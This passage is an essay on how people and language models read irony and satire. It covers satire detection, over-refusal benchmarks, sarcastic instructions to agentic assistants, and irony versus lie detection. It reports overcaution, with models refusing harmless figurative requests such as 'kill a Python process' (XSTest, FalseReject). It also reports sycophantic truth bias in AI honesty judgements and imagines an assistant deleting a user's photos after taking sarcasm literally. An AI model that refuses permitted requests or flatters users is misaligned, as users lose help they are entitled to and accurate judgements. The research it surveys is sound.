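For *Reverse-Engineering Satire* (2019), Robert West and Eric Horvitz built an online game in which players changed as little as possible in a satirical headline to make other people think it was serious. For example, replacing "spilling" with "drilling" turns "BP Ready To Resume Oil Spilling" into an ordinary business headline. Players made most of their changes towards the end of the headline, where a comedian would put the punchline. The jokes often treated two different things as if they were alike, just as the BP headline treats an accident as a line of business.

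Each pair works much like the matched stories about the singers, except that the wording changes instead of the situation. The two headlines have the same topic, style and supposed source, so a program that calls one satirical and the other serious must be using the difference between "spilling" and "drilling". But it could get the pair right without inferring the writer's intent, just by using the fact that companies don't plan oil spills. A reader who had never heard of BP's 2010 spill would still miss the target of the joke.

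A satire detector also has to avoid flagging strange but sincere news. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) gave four models real articles without naming their sources and asked whether they were true. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called celebrity stories fake 10.1 percentage points more often than serious news, and GPT-5.2 did so 8.8 points more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Rewriting the celebrity stories in the style of serious news changed the results only a little and inconsistently, so tone was not the main reason. In a sample of the mistakes, the models often treated claims about private life as impossible to verify or entertainment journalism as inherently less reliable. Lai didn't study satire, but a filter with the same bias could easily discard a true story because it sounds like gossip.

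### People who believe satire

People make these mistakes too, sometimes even when the signs of satire are clear. In *The Irony of Satire* (2009), Heather LaMarre, Kristen Landreville and Michael Beam studied how 332 people understood Stephen Colbert, a comedian who played a pompous conservative commentator on American television. They reported that conservative and liberal viewers found him equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to say that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said.

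The viewers could see and hear Colbert and the studio audience laughing at him, so a pipeline that strips away context can't explain the result. Most viewers probably understood that he was joking. They disagreed about what he really believed, and each side tended to think he shared its own opinions. In terms of the pretence theory, the conservative viewers recognised that Colbert was playing a part but misjudged his attitude to it. A test with only the question "Is this satire?" would not have detected this error.

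R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen studied how many people believe satirical stories in *Too Many People Think Satirical News Is Real* (2019). Every two weeks for six months, they picked ten widely shared false political stories and asked more than 800 Americans whether they believed claims taken from them. Of 23 claims from the Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical website, eight were confidently believed by at least 15% of Republicans. Democrats were more often fooled by the Onion. Nearly one in eight was certain of the Onion's claim that a White House adviser had questioned the value of the rule of law.

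These figures may overstate how many people misread satire, because the surveys presented claims without the articles they came from. A participant might never have seen the joke and believed the claim because it sounded like something the adviser would say. The AI Overview about rocks also took a claim out of its setting. Republicans and Democrats each tended to believe bad things about the other side, which suggests that people judge such claims largely by what they already think of the target.

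Labels can make people less likely to take satire as fact. In an experiment with 218 people, Garrett and Poulsen (2019) compared three warnings on false political posts. The warnings said that fact-checkers disputed the post, that other users disputed it, or that the publisher described itself as a source of humour. Only the humour label clearly reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them, and it worked best on people otherwise inclined to believe them.

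Someone who distrusts fact-checkers can dismiss their verdict as biased, but it is hard to argue with a publisher who says he was joking. A satire label tells readers what the author intended, which satire leaves unsaid, though it may also spoil the joke. The label also has to stay attached. Black added one within hours, but copies circulated without it for five years.

### How to tell the explanations apart

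None of these incidents alone shows whether a model misread the author, trusted a bad source or received a text without the signs that it was satire. Researchers could find out by giving a model the same article in two forms, one with the publication's name, the date and the original layout, and the other as plain text. For each form, they would ask what the author wanted readers to believe in one chat, and ask a factual question, such as how many rocks a person should eat, in another.

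With an article as absurd as the one about rocks, a model shouldn't need the Onion's name, so the results would point to different causes:

| What the author intended, from plain text | What the author intended, with source and layout | Factual answer | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To inform" | "To inform" | One rock a day in both forms | The model misreads the joke and ignores the source |
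| "To inform" | "To amuse" | One rock a day from plain text only | The model needs signs that the search software may remove |
| "To amuse" | "To amuse" | One rock a day in both forms | The model recognises the joke but doesn't use this when it answers |
| "To amuse" | "To amuse" | None | The fault lies elsewhere, such as in the passages that the software selects |

A plausible story like Black's would test source judgement better. A model given only the story's text could only guess that he was joking, so it could reasonably believe him or say that the claim needs checking. Believing him would be unreasonable if the model had also been shown the date "1 April" and a note calling the story a prank.

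Asking about intent first in the same chat would spoil the test, because the question would lead the model to suspect that the author may have had a motive. Mukhametsharip and colleagues' captions showed that a prompt about an author's message can easily make a model see sarcasm in an accident. The researchers would also need to include true stories that sound like satire, or a model that calls everything a joke would pass. They would have to write new articles, since any recent model was probably trained on many accounts of Google's AI repeating The Onion's advice to eat rocks.

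To test the search software as well, they could add a third form with only the passages the software would pass to the model. If the model recognizes the joke in the full plain text but misses it in those passages, the likely reason is that they leave out the cobblestones and ice cream.

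## Do the same failures affect how models follow instructions?

An AI system that takes satire as fact can misinform its user, and if it misreads what the user means, it may do something she never wanted. Many assistants can now send messages, run programs or delete files. If an assistant mistakenly deletes half of a user's photographs and she writes, "Brilliant, now do the other half," she wants it to stop, but an assistant that takes her literally could delete the rest.

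People often make requests indirectly, jokingly or with exaggeration, so an assistant has to infer what they want from more than their words. If understanding irony requires the same kind of inference, a model that is bad at irony should also be bad at interpreting such requests.

### Three ways to misread a request

| Error | What the user writes | What the user wants | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
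| Obeying sarcasm | "Brilliant, now do the other half" | An end to the deleting | Deletes the other half |
| Taking a sincere request as a joke | "Put a spelling mistake in every line" | Spelling mistakes | Plays along but writes nothing |
| Refusing a figure of speech | "How do I make my wife explode with laughter?" | To amuse his wife | Refuses to help him hurt her |

A model that obeys a sarcastic instruction has missed the irony, and one that takes a sincere request as a joke has raised a false alarm. A model that leans towards seeing irony, as GPT-5 did with Guo and colleagues' stories, might seldom obey sarcasm but doubt many sincere requests. Refusing a request because of a figure of speech needn't involve irony.

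A model may fail to follow an odd instruction because it misreads the user's intent or because of habit. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests sincere but odd instructions, such as requests for deliberate typing errors or wrong answers. It attributes the difficulty to habit, because training data rarely includes requests for mistakes. A model that corrects the spelling may therefore have understood that the user wasn't joking.

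### How to kill a Python process

Refusals are the best-studied of these errors. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones, with 25 questions for each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, harmless meaning, as in "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program written in Python. Another uses figures of speech, such as killing time at an airport. The test also includes 200 dangerous questions, made with small edits to the harmless ones, for instance to ask about killing a person, so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

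These are the results for the 25 figures of speech. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer puts before the conversation.

| Model | Refused outright | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with its original system prompt | 12% | 68% |
| Llama 2, without it | 4% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B, without a system prompt | 0% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B, with a safety prompt | 4% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |

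In most of its partial refusals, Llama 2 refused the literal request and then answered the figurative one, so it had found the right meaning. For example, it told one user that it couldn't promote harmful activities, then listed ways to pass the time at an airport. Removing the system prompt cut full and partial refusals from 80% to 36%, although this change can't have improved the model's knowledge of idioms.

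With the original prompt, Llama 2 also refused outright 96% of the questions about violence or crime in safe settings, such as killing someone in a video game. Those questions contain no figure of speech to misread. Röttger and colleagues think the models reacted to words like "kill", perhaps because these had mostly appeared in dangerous requests during safety training. Reacting to single words is a shortcut, like treating "lol" as proof of sarcasm, so XSTest is weak evidence about whether models grasp speaker intent.

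Current models rarely make these mistakes on XSTest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, reports that six models, including Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's safe questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists the test as saturated. The questions have been public since 2023, so developers may have trained models on them. The same six models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the requests in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless requests that look unsafe. However, they could have refused these out of caution about the topic, without misreading the request.

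A model can do well on XSTest and still misjudge irony. GPT-5 overestimated the irony in Guo and colleagues' stories, but it scored 0.97 out of 1 on a version of XSTest, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). That version apparently combines safe and dangerous questions.

### Hints and implied answers

Requests often depend on what a speaker implies. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested whether models understand implied meaning, using 600 indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. In one, Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday and he replies that he has to work. The model has to decide whether he means yes or no. People were right 86.2% of the time. GPT-4 scored 81.8% without examples and 86.5% when the researchers gave it five worked examples and had it reason in steps.

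They also compared two versions of a Cohere model, one with extra training on varied instructions. With five examples in the prompt, that version scored 75.4% and the other 65.1%. Training a model to follow instructions may therefore help it understand hints, which suggests the two abilities are related. But without examples the gap was under two points, and the test didn't measure irony.

Implied meanings are harder to recognise in natural conversation than in constructed dialogues. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026), the best model recognised 81% of the implied meanings in constructed dialogues, compared with 91% for people. In dialogues from real telephone conversations, the figures were 60% and 78%. There were only 50 of these dialogues, so the gap between the model and people amounts to nine answers.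 Models could also often pick the right meaning without seeing the remark or its context, presumably by judging which meaning was likely anyway.

The study also tested whether models notice when a speaker takes a hint back. Suppose Bo offers to help at a party, and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Bo will probably take this as a request. If Aya adds that Cai must have done it by now, Bo should at least check before going to the shop. Models had particular trouble with such changes in natural dialogue, and an assistant with the same weakness might carry out a task that its user had already dropped.

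Models can also read too much into a sincere request. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) kept a question the same and changed its context. In one item, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks for the volume to go down. People took this as a request, but a model took it as an apology for "not considering your love for music". Across 400 items with five options each, people averaged 88% and twelve models scored between 45% and 67%. Some of these items were chosen because models and people disagreed about them, so the scores exaggerate the usual gap.

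If the same weakness made both irony and requests hard for models, those that were better at one should be better at the other. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) tested four models on both. With a plain prompt, the models scored 76% to 80% on indirect speech and 40% to 64% on irony, and the model with the highest irony score had the lowest score on indirect speech. Four models are far too few to establish a correlation, but the results show that a model can understand most indirect requests and still miss a lot of irony, as Deliens and colleagues' autistic participants did. Lenci's point about stock phrases may partly explain this.

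### Working out a goal from words and actions

An assistant may also be able to see what the user is doing. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system that interprets a user's words together with their actions. In one test, a person and a robot move around a grid with locked doors, keys and four coloured gems. The person wants one gem and asks the robot for "the red key", but there are several red keys.

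The system considers each gem she might want, works out how she and the robot could reach it together, and calculates:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

It assumes that she mostly takes efficient steps towards her goal and that her words summarise part of her plan. A language model estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to use those words. Here is a smaller example with three gems and invented numbers:

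| Gem she may want | Key she needs | Prior | Chance of her steps | Chance of "the red key" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Red, on the left | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Blue | Red, on the right | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Green | Blue | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0% |

Her words rule out the green gem and her steps favour the yellow one, so neither would have been enough alone. The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. If it still can't tell which gem she wants, it may unlock a door that leads to two of them.

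On 30 of these problems, the system gave the true goal an average probability of 74%, compared with 67% for people. Its choices of how to help had a precision of 97%, compared with 58% for a literal program that picked any object matching the words and 39% for GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made many of the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so the literal program was bound to score poorly.

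Their system cannot recognise sarcasm because it assumes that an instruction describes something the speaker wants. Given "Now do the other half", it would look for the sincere plan that fits best. One possible solution is to add the rhetorical strategies from *(RSA)²*, so that the system also considers whether the user is being ironic. It could then compare her words with her actions, such as rushing to unplug the computer.

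### The missing test of sarcastic instructions

No published study seems to have tested whether models obey sarcastic instructions, or whether models with better irony scores follow instructions better. *Sarc7* (2025) mentions the danger of a system acting on a sarcastic command, but it tests how well models classify and write sarcasm.

*ParaS2S* (2025), a benchmark for spoken conversation, includes remarks to an assistant that are recognizable as sarcastic only from the speaker's tone of voice. In one, the user is "so glad" that the assistant is handling something and asks it to explain its plan. Even if the gladness is sarcastic, the user still wants the explanation, so an assistant that missed the sarcasm could still do the right thing, though its reply might sound too cheerful.

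In *Is the Pope Catholic?*, Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) came closer by testing how models reply to non-literal remarks, including irony. GPT-4 judged whether each reply more closely resembled one that suited the speaker's meaning or one that answered the literal words. Five open models averaged 50% to 55%, about chance. Models that recognised an intention in a multiple-choice test didn't reliably give a suitable reply. When the researchers told Mistral-7B what the speaker meant and which figure of speech the speaker had used, its score rose to 75%.

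These are old, small models, and the scoring is questionable. When Kelly says that she plans to read a million books, the method counts the reply "That's quite an ambitious reading list" as a literal misunderstanding, though a friend who got the joke might say exactly that.

A better test would give an assistant the same instruction in two situations and record what it does. In one, it has deleted half of the duplicate photographs a user wanted removed. In the other, it has deleted half of her only copies. In both, she then writes, "Brilliant, now do the other half." The assistant should continue in the first case and stop in the second. If it makes a mistake, researchers could ask it in a separate chat what the user wanted, to find out whether it misunderstood her or failed to act on what it understood.

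They could then compare the results with irony scores across many models. More capable models tend to do better at most things, so the comparison would have to control for general ability. A partial correlation does this:

*r* = (*r*<sub>IF</sub> − *r*<sub>IG</sub> × *r*<sub>FG</sub>) / √[(1 − *r*<sub>IG</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>FG</sub>²)]

If irony and instruction-following scores correlate at 0.7, and each correlates with general ability at 0.8, the partial correlation controlling for general ability is (0.7 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17. Most of the apparent connection would then be due to general ability. Training a model only on irony and finding that it obeyed fewer sarcastic instructions afterwards would be more convincing evidence of a connection.

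### Would it matter in practice?

A sceptic can reply that people who want something done usually say so plainly. That is probably true, although there seem to be no published figures on how often users give ironic instructions.

Instruction-following benchmarks also tend to test explicit requirements. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) uses constraints that a program can check. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 42.1%, largely because it often failed to put its answer inside the required tags, so the program checked the model's reasoning instead. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a model understands irony.

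An assistant can also ask what the user means, but it has to choose when to ask. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a block-building game. Two speakers, Pia and Lisa, each give 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out a colour or a number. The model can always fill Pia's gaps from context, but the obvious guess is right for only four of Lisa's 12. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5.

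If the model asks and then builds correctly, it gets 5 points. If it guesses with a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points, so asking is better when *p* is below 75%. Once a model has learned how the two speakers differ, it should ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions and Pia about none.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
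|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models adapted much to the speaker. In a separate experiment where it couldn't ask questions, GPT-5.1 was clearly less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's, yet when it could ask questions, it never asked Lisa any. These results suggest that a model may doubt an instruction and still act on it, though Bila and colleagues didn't test irony.

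A model that takes a sarcastic order literally may not recognize that the order is ambiguous. A developer can reduce the danger by having the assistant ask for confirmation before every deletion, whether or not it detects sarcasm. This would protect the remaining photographs but would also add a question to every sincere request to delete a file.

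## Does reading irony help to detect lies?

An assistant that obeys a sarcastic order has taken its user too literally. A shop might also use a model to assess complaints from customers it shouldn't believe, such as a man who has received his sofa but says it never arrived. The sarcastic user and the lying customer both say things they don't believe, so one might expect a model that is good at recognizing irony to be good at detecting lies too.

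### Open and hidden untruthfulness

In the 2018 book *Irony, Deception and Humour*, the linguist Marta Dynel distinguishes overt from covert untruthfulness. Speakers who use irony, metaphor or exaggeration are overtly untruthful, meaning that they say something they believe to be false and want the listener to notice. Liars are covertly untruthful because they hope the listener won't notice. A speaker can also be overt with one audience and covert with another, like the Reddit users who wrote about Trump's rabies.

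A clash between words and facts can't show a listener which kind of untruthfulness he is hearing. Noticing one also requires the facts, and liars usually prefer listeners who don't have them:

| | The listener knows how they sang | The listener doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The soprano is being ironic | Her words clash with what he heard, and her tone or face may help | He has only her tone, her face and what he knows of her |
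| The soprano is lying | Her words clash with what he heard, because she misjudged what he knew | He has only what she fails to hide |

In most irony tests the facts are known (top left of this table), while in most real attempts to catch a liar they aren't (bottom right). A model that only detects clashes between a statement and the facts fails in both lie cases, because it labels the lie ironic if it has the facts and accepts it as true if it doesn't.

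### Irony as a test of vigilance

Diana Mazzarella and Nausicaa Pouscoulous nevertheless give a reason to expect a connection in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*. Their account is based on epistemic vigilance, the abilities that protect people from false information, whether it comes from someone who is mistaken or someone who is lying. In their example, Diana has recommended a restaurant to Nausicaa and Richard. The food is dreadful, and Nausicaa tells Richard that it is "really succulent". Richard can check several things:

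1. **The claim.** Does it fit what he has just tasted?
2. **Her competence.** Could she be wrong? She ordered the food and ate it, so probably not.
3. **Her honesty.** Is she trying to make him believe it?
4. **Her own vigilance.** Has she judged Diana's opinion and found it ridiculous?

Checking the claim and the speaker's competence and honesty would also help Richard catch mistakes and lies. His last check is to judge how well somebody else detects falsehood, which Mazzarella and Pouscoulous call second-order vigilance. People do this outside irony too, as when they learn to distrust the news of an honest but gullible friend who keeps repeating absurd tabloid stories. In irony, second-order vigilance lets the listener recognise the speaker's scorn for the thought she is echoing.

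If this is right, people who are good at judging competence and honesty should tend to be better at understanding irony, and children should learn to suspect lies before they understand irony. The account gives less reason to expect that people who are good at understanding irony will be good at detecting lies. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous argue that a listener doesn't have to rule out mistakes and lies before recognising irony. When the speaker's voice or face makes her meaning plain, he may recognise the irony directly, which doesn't prepare him to detect a liar who shows no such signs.

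They also argue that noticing a clash is neither necessary nor sufficient for recognising irony. Suppose Diana loved the food and Nausicaa didn't. If Nausicaa calls it succulent in a mocking voice, Diana can recognise the irony even though the words match her own opinion. If Diana sincerely calls it succulent, Nausicaa will notice a clash with her own opinion, but she shouldn't conclude that Diana is joking.

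### Are children who are good at one good at the other?

Children seem to learn these skills in roughly the predicted order. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous describe studies in which young children took irony for a mistake and older ones took it for a lie. In one, by Amy Demorest and colleagues, even nine-year-olds tended to interpret ironic remarks as lies, and children didn't reliably tell the two apart until they were 13. Matsui, in *Component Processes of Irony Comprehension in Children*, attributes such errors to vigilance that is still developing. Zhao and colleagues found far fewer of these errors among Chinese children, so the pattern isn't universal. The order also doesn't prove that the skills are connected, since unrelated skills can develop in a consistent order too.

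Ana Milosavljevic and colleagues looked for this connection in children aged five to seven. They measured how wary each child was of unreliable informants and tested the children's understanding of irony by having them choose pictures. According to the Universitat de Girona's *The Developmental Puzzle of Irony Understanding*, the more vigilant children understood irony better. The researchers also varied the reliability of the person the ironic speaker was mocking. On the vigilance account, mockery should be easier to recognize when its target is often wrong, but the target's reliability made no difference.

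The correlation therefore supports a link between the two abilities, but because the manipulation failed, it's unclear how vigilance would help. An unreliable informant may also just be mistaken, so a child who distrusts him hasn't necessarily detected a lie.

Yeter, Kooi and colleagues, in *It takes one to know one* (2025), asked 128 Dutch-speaking children aged 4 to 14 to detect a lie. In the story, a mother finds a half-eaten apple in her bed and asks her two sons who put "something" there. Peter says he didn't put anything in her bed, and Tom says he didn't put an apple there. Tom has given himself away, because his mother never mentioned an apple. The researchers call this semantic leakage, letting slip something that an honest person couldn't have known.

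The children were 73% accurate at identifying Tom for this reason, and the 12-year-olds made almost no mistakes. Children who understood first-order false beliefs did better, even after the researchers allowed for age. This makes sense because the children have to work out what Tom could have known if he were innocent. They don't have to consider what Tom thinks his mother knows, although considering it would have helped Tom lie better.

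Yeter and colleagues didn't test irony. Bosco and Gabbatore tested 120 Italian children on both irony and deceit, and the scores for spoken deceit and spoken irony correlated at 0.51. But older children did better at both, and the averages and spreads for each age group suggest that the correlation among children of about the same age was only around 0.25. Many of the older children also had nearly perfect scores for deceit, which leaves little variation for irony scores to predict. The scores cover production as well as understanding, so the correlation doesn't measure detection alone.

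Telling lies may also be connected with irony. *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models*, a 2025 paper, notes that children begin to distinguish jokes from lies at about the age when their own lies start to fool people. Both abilities require some idea of what the other person knows.

For adults, the evidence is mostly indirect. The people with right-hemisphere damage who confused lies with jokes were judging stories that included what had really happened. Someone trying to catch a liar rarely has that information.

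### How badly people detect lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents covering 24,483 people who had tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or special equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

In signal detection terms, these averages imply a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.20, whereas people judging irony in Guo and colleagues' stories had a *d′* of 1.42. People were also too ready to see irony (*c* = −0.41) but somewhat reluctant to see lies (*c* of about 0.18). The comparison is unfair to lie-catchers, because Guo and colleagues' readers knew how the performance had gone. But the two tasks really do differ in this way, since an ironist normally relies on the listener having such knowledge and a liar normally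 relies on the listener lacking it.

*Why do lie-catchers fail* (2011) compares two explanations for why people are poor at detecting lies. They may look for the wrong signs, or liars may give off few signs. People strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59), so they may disbelieve someone who is honest but flustered. However, Yeter and colleagues report that adults use semantic leakage when a liar slips in this way, but do no better than chance when a lie contains none. That suggests a shortage of good signs is at least part of the problem.

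Ironists deliberately signal that they don't mean what they say, for example by drawling, exaggerating or keeping a suspiciously straight face, while liars suppress whatever signs they can. A reputation for joking also helps an ironist, whereas a liar would rather have a reputation for honesty. In a study that Mazzarella and Pouscoulous describe, people found the same remarks more sarcastic when they came from someone in a job associated with irony, such as a comedian, than from someone like an English professor.

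Bayes' theorem shows how little an ordinary person's suspicion is worth as a result. In its odds form:

odds of a lie after the verdict = odds before × P("liar" | lie) / P("liar" | truth)

Bond and DePaulo's judges said "liar" for 47% of lies and 39% of truths, so a verdict of "liar" multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.47 / 0.39, or about 1.2. If one statement in ten is a lie, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the verdict raises the probability of a lie from 10% to only about 12%.

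People may be right to be trusting. According to Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, and this usually works because most people are honest most of the time. In most experiments, however, half the statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data with this in mind. If only one statement in ten were a lie, the same judges would be right 60% of the time (0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%). Someone who believed every statement would be right 90% of the time but would never catch a liar.

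### Language models as judges of honesty

Researchers measure truth bias as the share of all statements that a judge calls truthful. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) compared people with language models on nearly 1,000 judgements. People were 50% to 53% accurate and called 59% to 64% of the statements truthful. The models called 67% to 99% of them truthful. If half the statements are lies, a judge that calls 99% of all statements truthful can catch at most 2% of the lies.

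GPT-4 also didn't raise the possibility of deception unless the researchers asked about it. Irony tests may hide a similar weakness, because a question such as "Is this remark ironic?" already suggests that the speaker may not mean what she says.

Newer models were less trusting. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) collected 4,800 judgements from eight models, using several different prompts. Models that reason before answering showed less truth bias than the others, but still more than people usually do. The paper also reports signs of sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. A sycophantic model might believe a liar because disbelief seems unfriendly.

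Markowitz and Levine found that a model's bias can also change direction. In *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (2025), they describe 12 experiments in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, judged whether people were lying. The researchers varied what people talked about and for how long, whether the model got video or only sound, how many people were lying, and what persona the model was supposed to adopt.

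Gemini did best when people described their feelings about friends, with an accuracy of just under 58%. It called 71.7% of those statements truthful. If half were lies, its accuracy on each kind follows from these two figures:

accuracy on truths = overall accuracy + truth bias − 50%

accuracy on lies = overall accuracy − truth bias + 50%

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Called truthful | Accuracy on truths | Accuracy on lies |
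|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Bond and DePaulo) | 54% | 57% | 61% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, on feelings about friends | 58% | 72% | 79% | 36% |

Gemini's higher overall score thus came with fewer lies caught. It was right more often about honest people because it believed nearly everyone.

When people denied cheating, Gemini did the opposite and judged more than three quarters of them to be lying. If half of them had actually cheated, Gemini would have wrongly accused at least half of the honest ones. In another set of interviews, which people judge correctly more than 70% of the time, Gemini did worse than chance. Its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the proportion of liars was realistic instead of fixed by the experimenters.

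A strongly biased judge's accuracy can collapse like that even if the judge doesn't change. A judge who calls nine in ten people liars, whatever they say, will be right 50% of the time if half of them are lying, but only 18% of the time if one in ten is (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). So an accuracy figure for lie detection means little unless we also know the share of liars and the judge's bias.

Gemini may have been responding to the topic more than to the person. A denial of cheating sounds like something a cheat would say, although innocent people also deny cheating. Markowitz and Levine call this a guilt bias and advise against using certain language models for lie detection. Markowitz told MSUToday (2025) that the research was partly meant to caution professionals who might use them this way. More capable models may well do better, but *Reasoning Isn't Enough* suggests that reasoning alone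 doesn't remove the bias.

Lies also vary widely. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on interviews from real trials, lies people told on an experimenter's instructions, and fake reviews. A witness may contradict earlier testimony, while the writer of a fake review may only need to sound like a satisfied customer. A model could be good at detecting one kind of lie and very bad at the other, and there is little reason to expect its irony score to predict both.

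### Could an irony score stand in for a lie-detection score?

None of these lie-detection experiments also tested the models on irony. Guo and colleagues came closer to testing both with Amy's lie to the director, which models mostly detected but still rated as ironic. The stories stated how badly she had sung and why she might hide it, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have detected the lie from her words alone.

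The biases don't match either, since those models labeled remarks as ironic too often, while most of the models that judged honesty labeled statements as honest too often. A model could therefore score well on irony because it tends to interpret remarks non-literally, and still classify most lies as honest.

Researchers could measure how irony comprehension relates to lie detection by recording people who make the same remark sincerely, as a lie, and as an ironic joke to someone who knows the truth. They would then ask many models to classify the recordings, with and without the relevant facts. If models use what each speaker thinks the listener knows, those that score higher on irony should also score higher on lies when given the facts. Without the facts, models should still recognise some of the irony from the speakers' signals, but their accuracy on lies should fall towards chance.

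If the correlation across models were 0.25, roughly what it was among Italian children of the same age, knowing a model's irony score would reduce the typical error in predicting its lie-detection score by 1 − √(1 − 0.25²), or about 3%. A correlation of 0.51, the children's figure before correcting for age, would reduce it by only 14%.

An irony test is more informative if it includes lies, as the lie-or-joke task does. A model that fails such a test will probably also misjudge liars when it has the facts, because it can't identify who is hiding something from whom. Passing shows that the model can classify a lie when it is given the facts. The shop can't give it the facts about the man on the sofa, and would learn more from its delivery records than from how he phrases his complaint.
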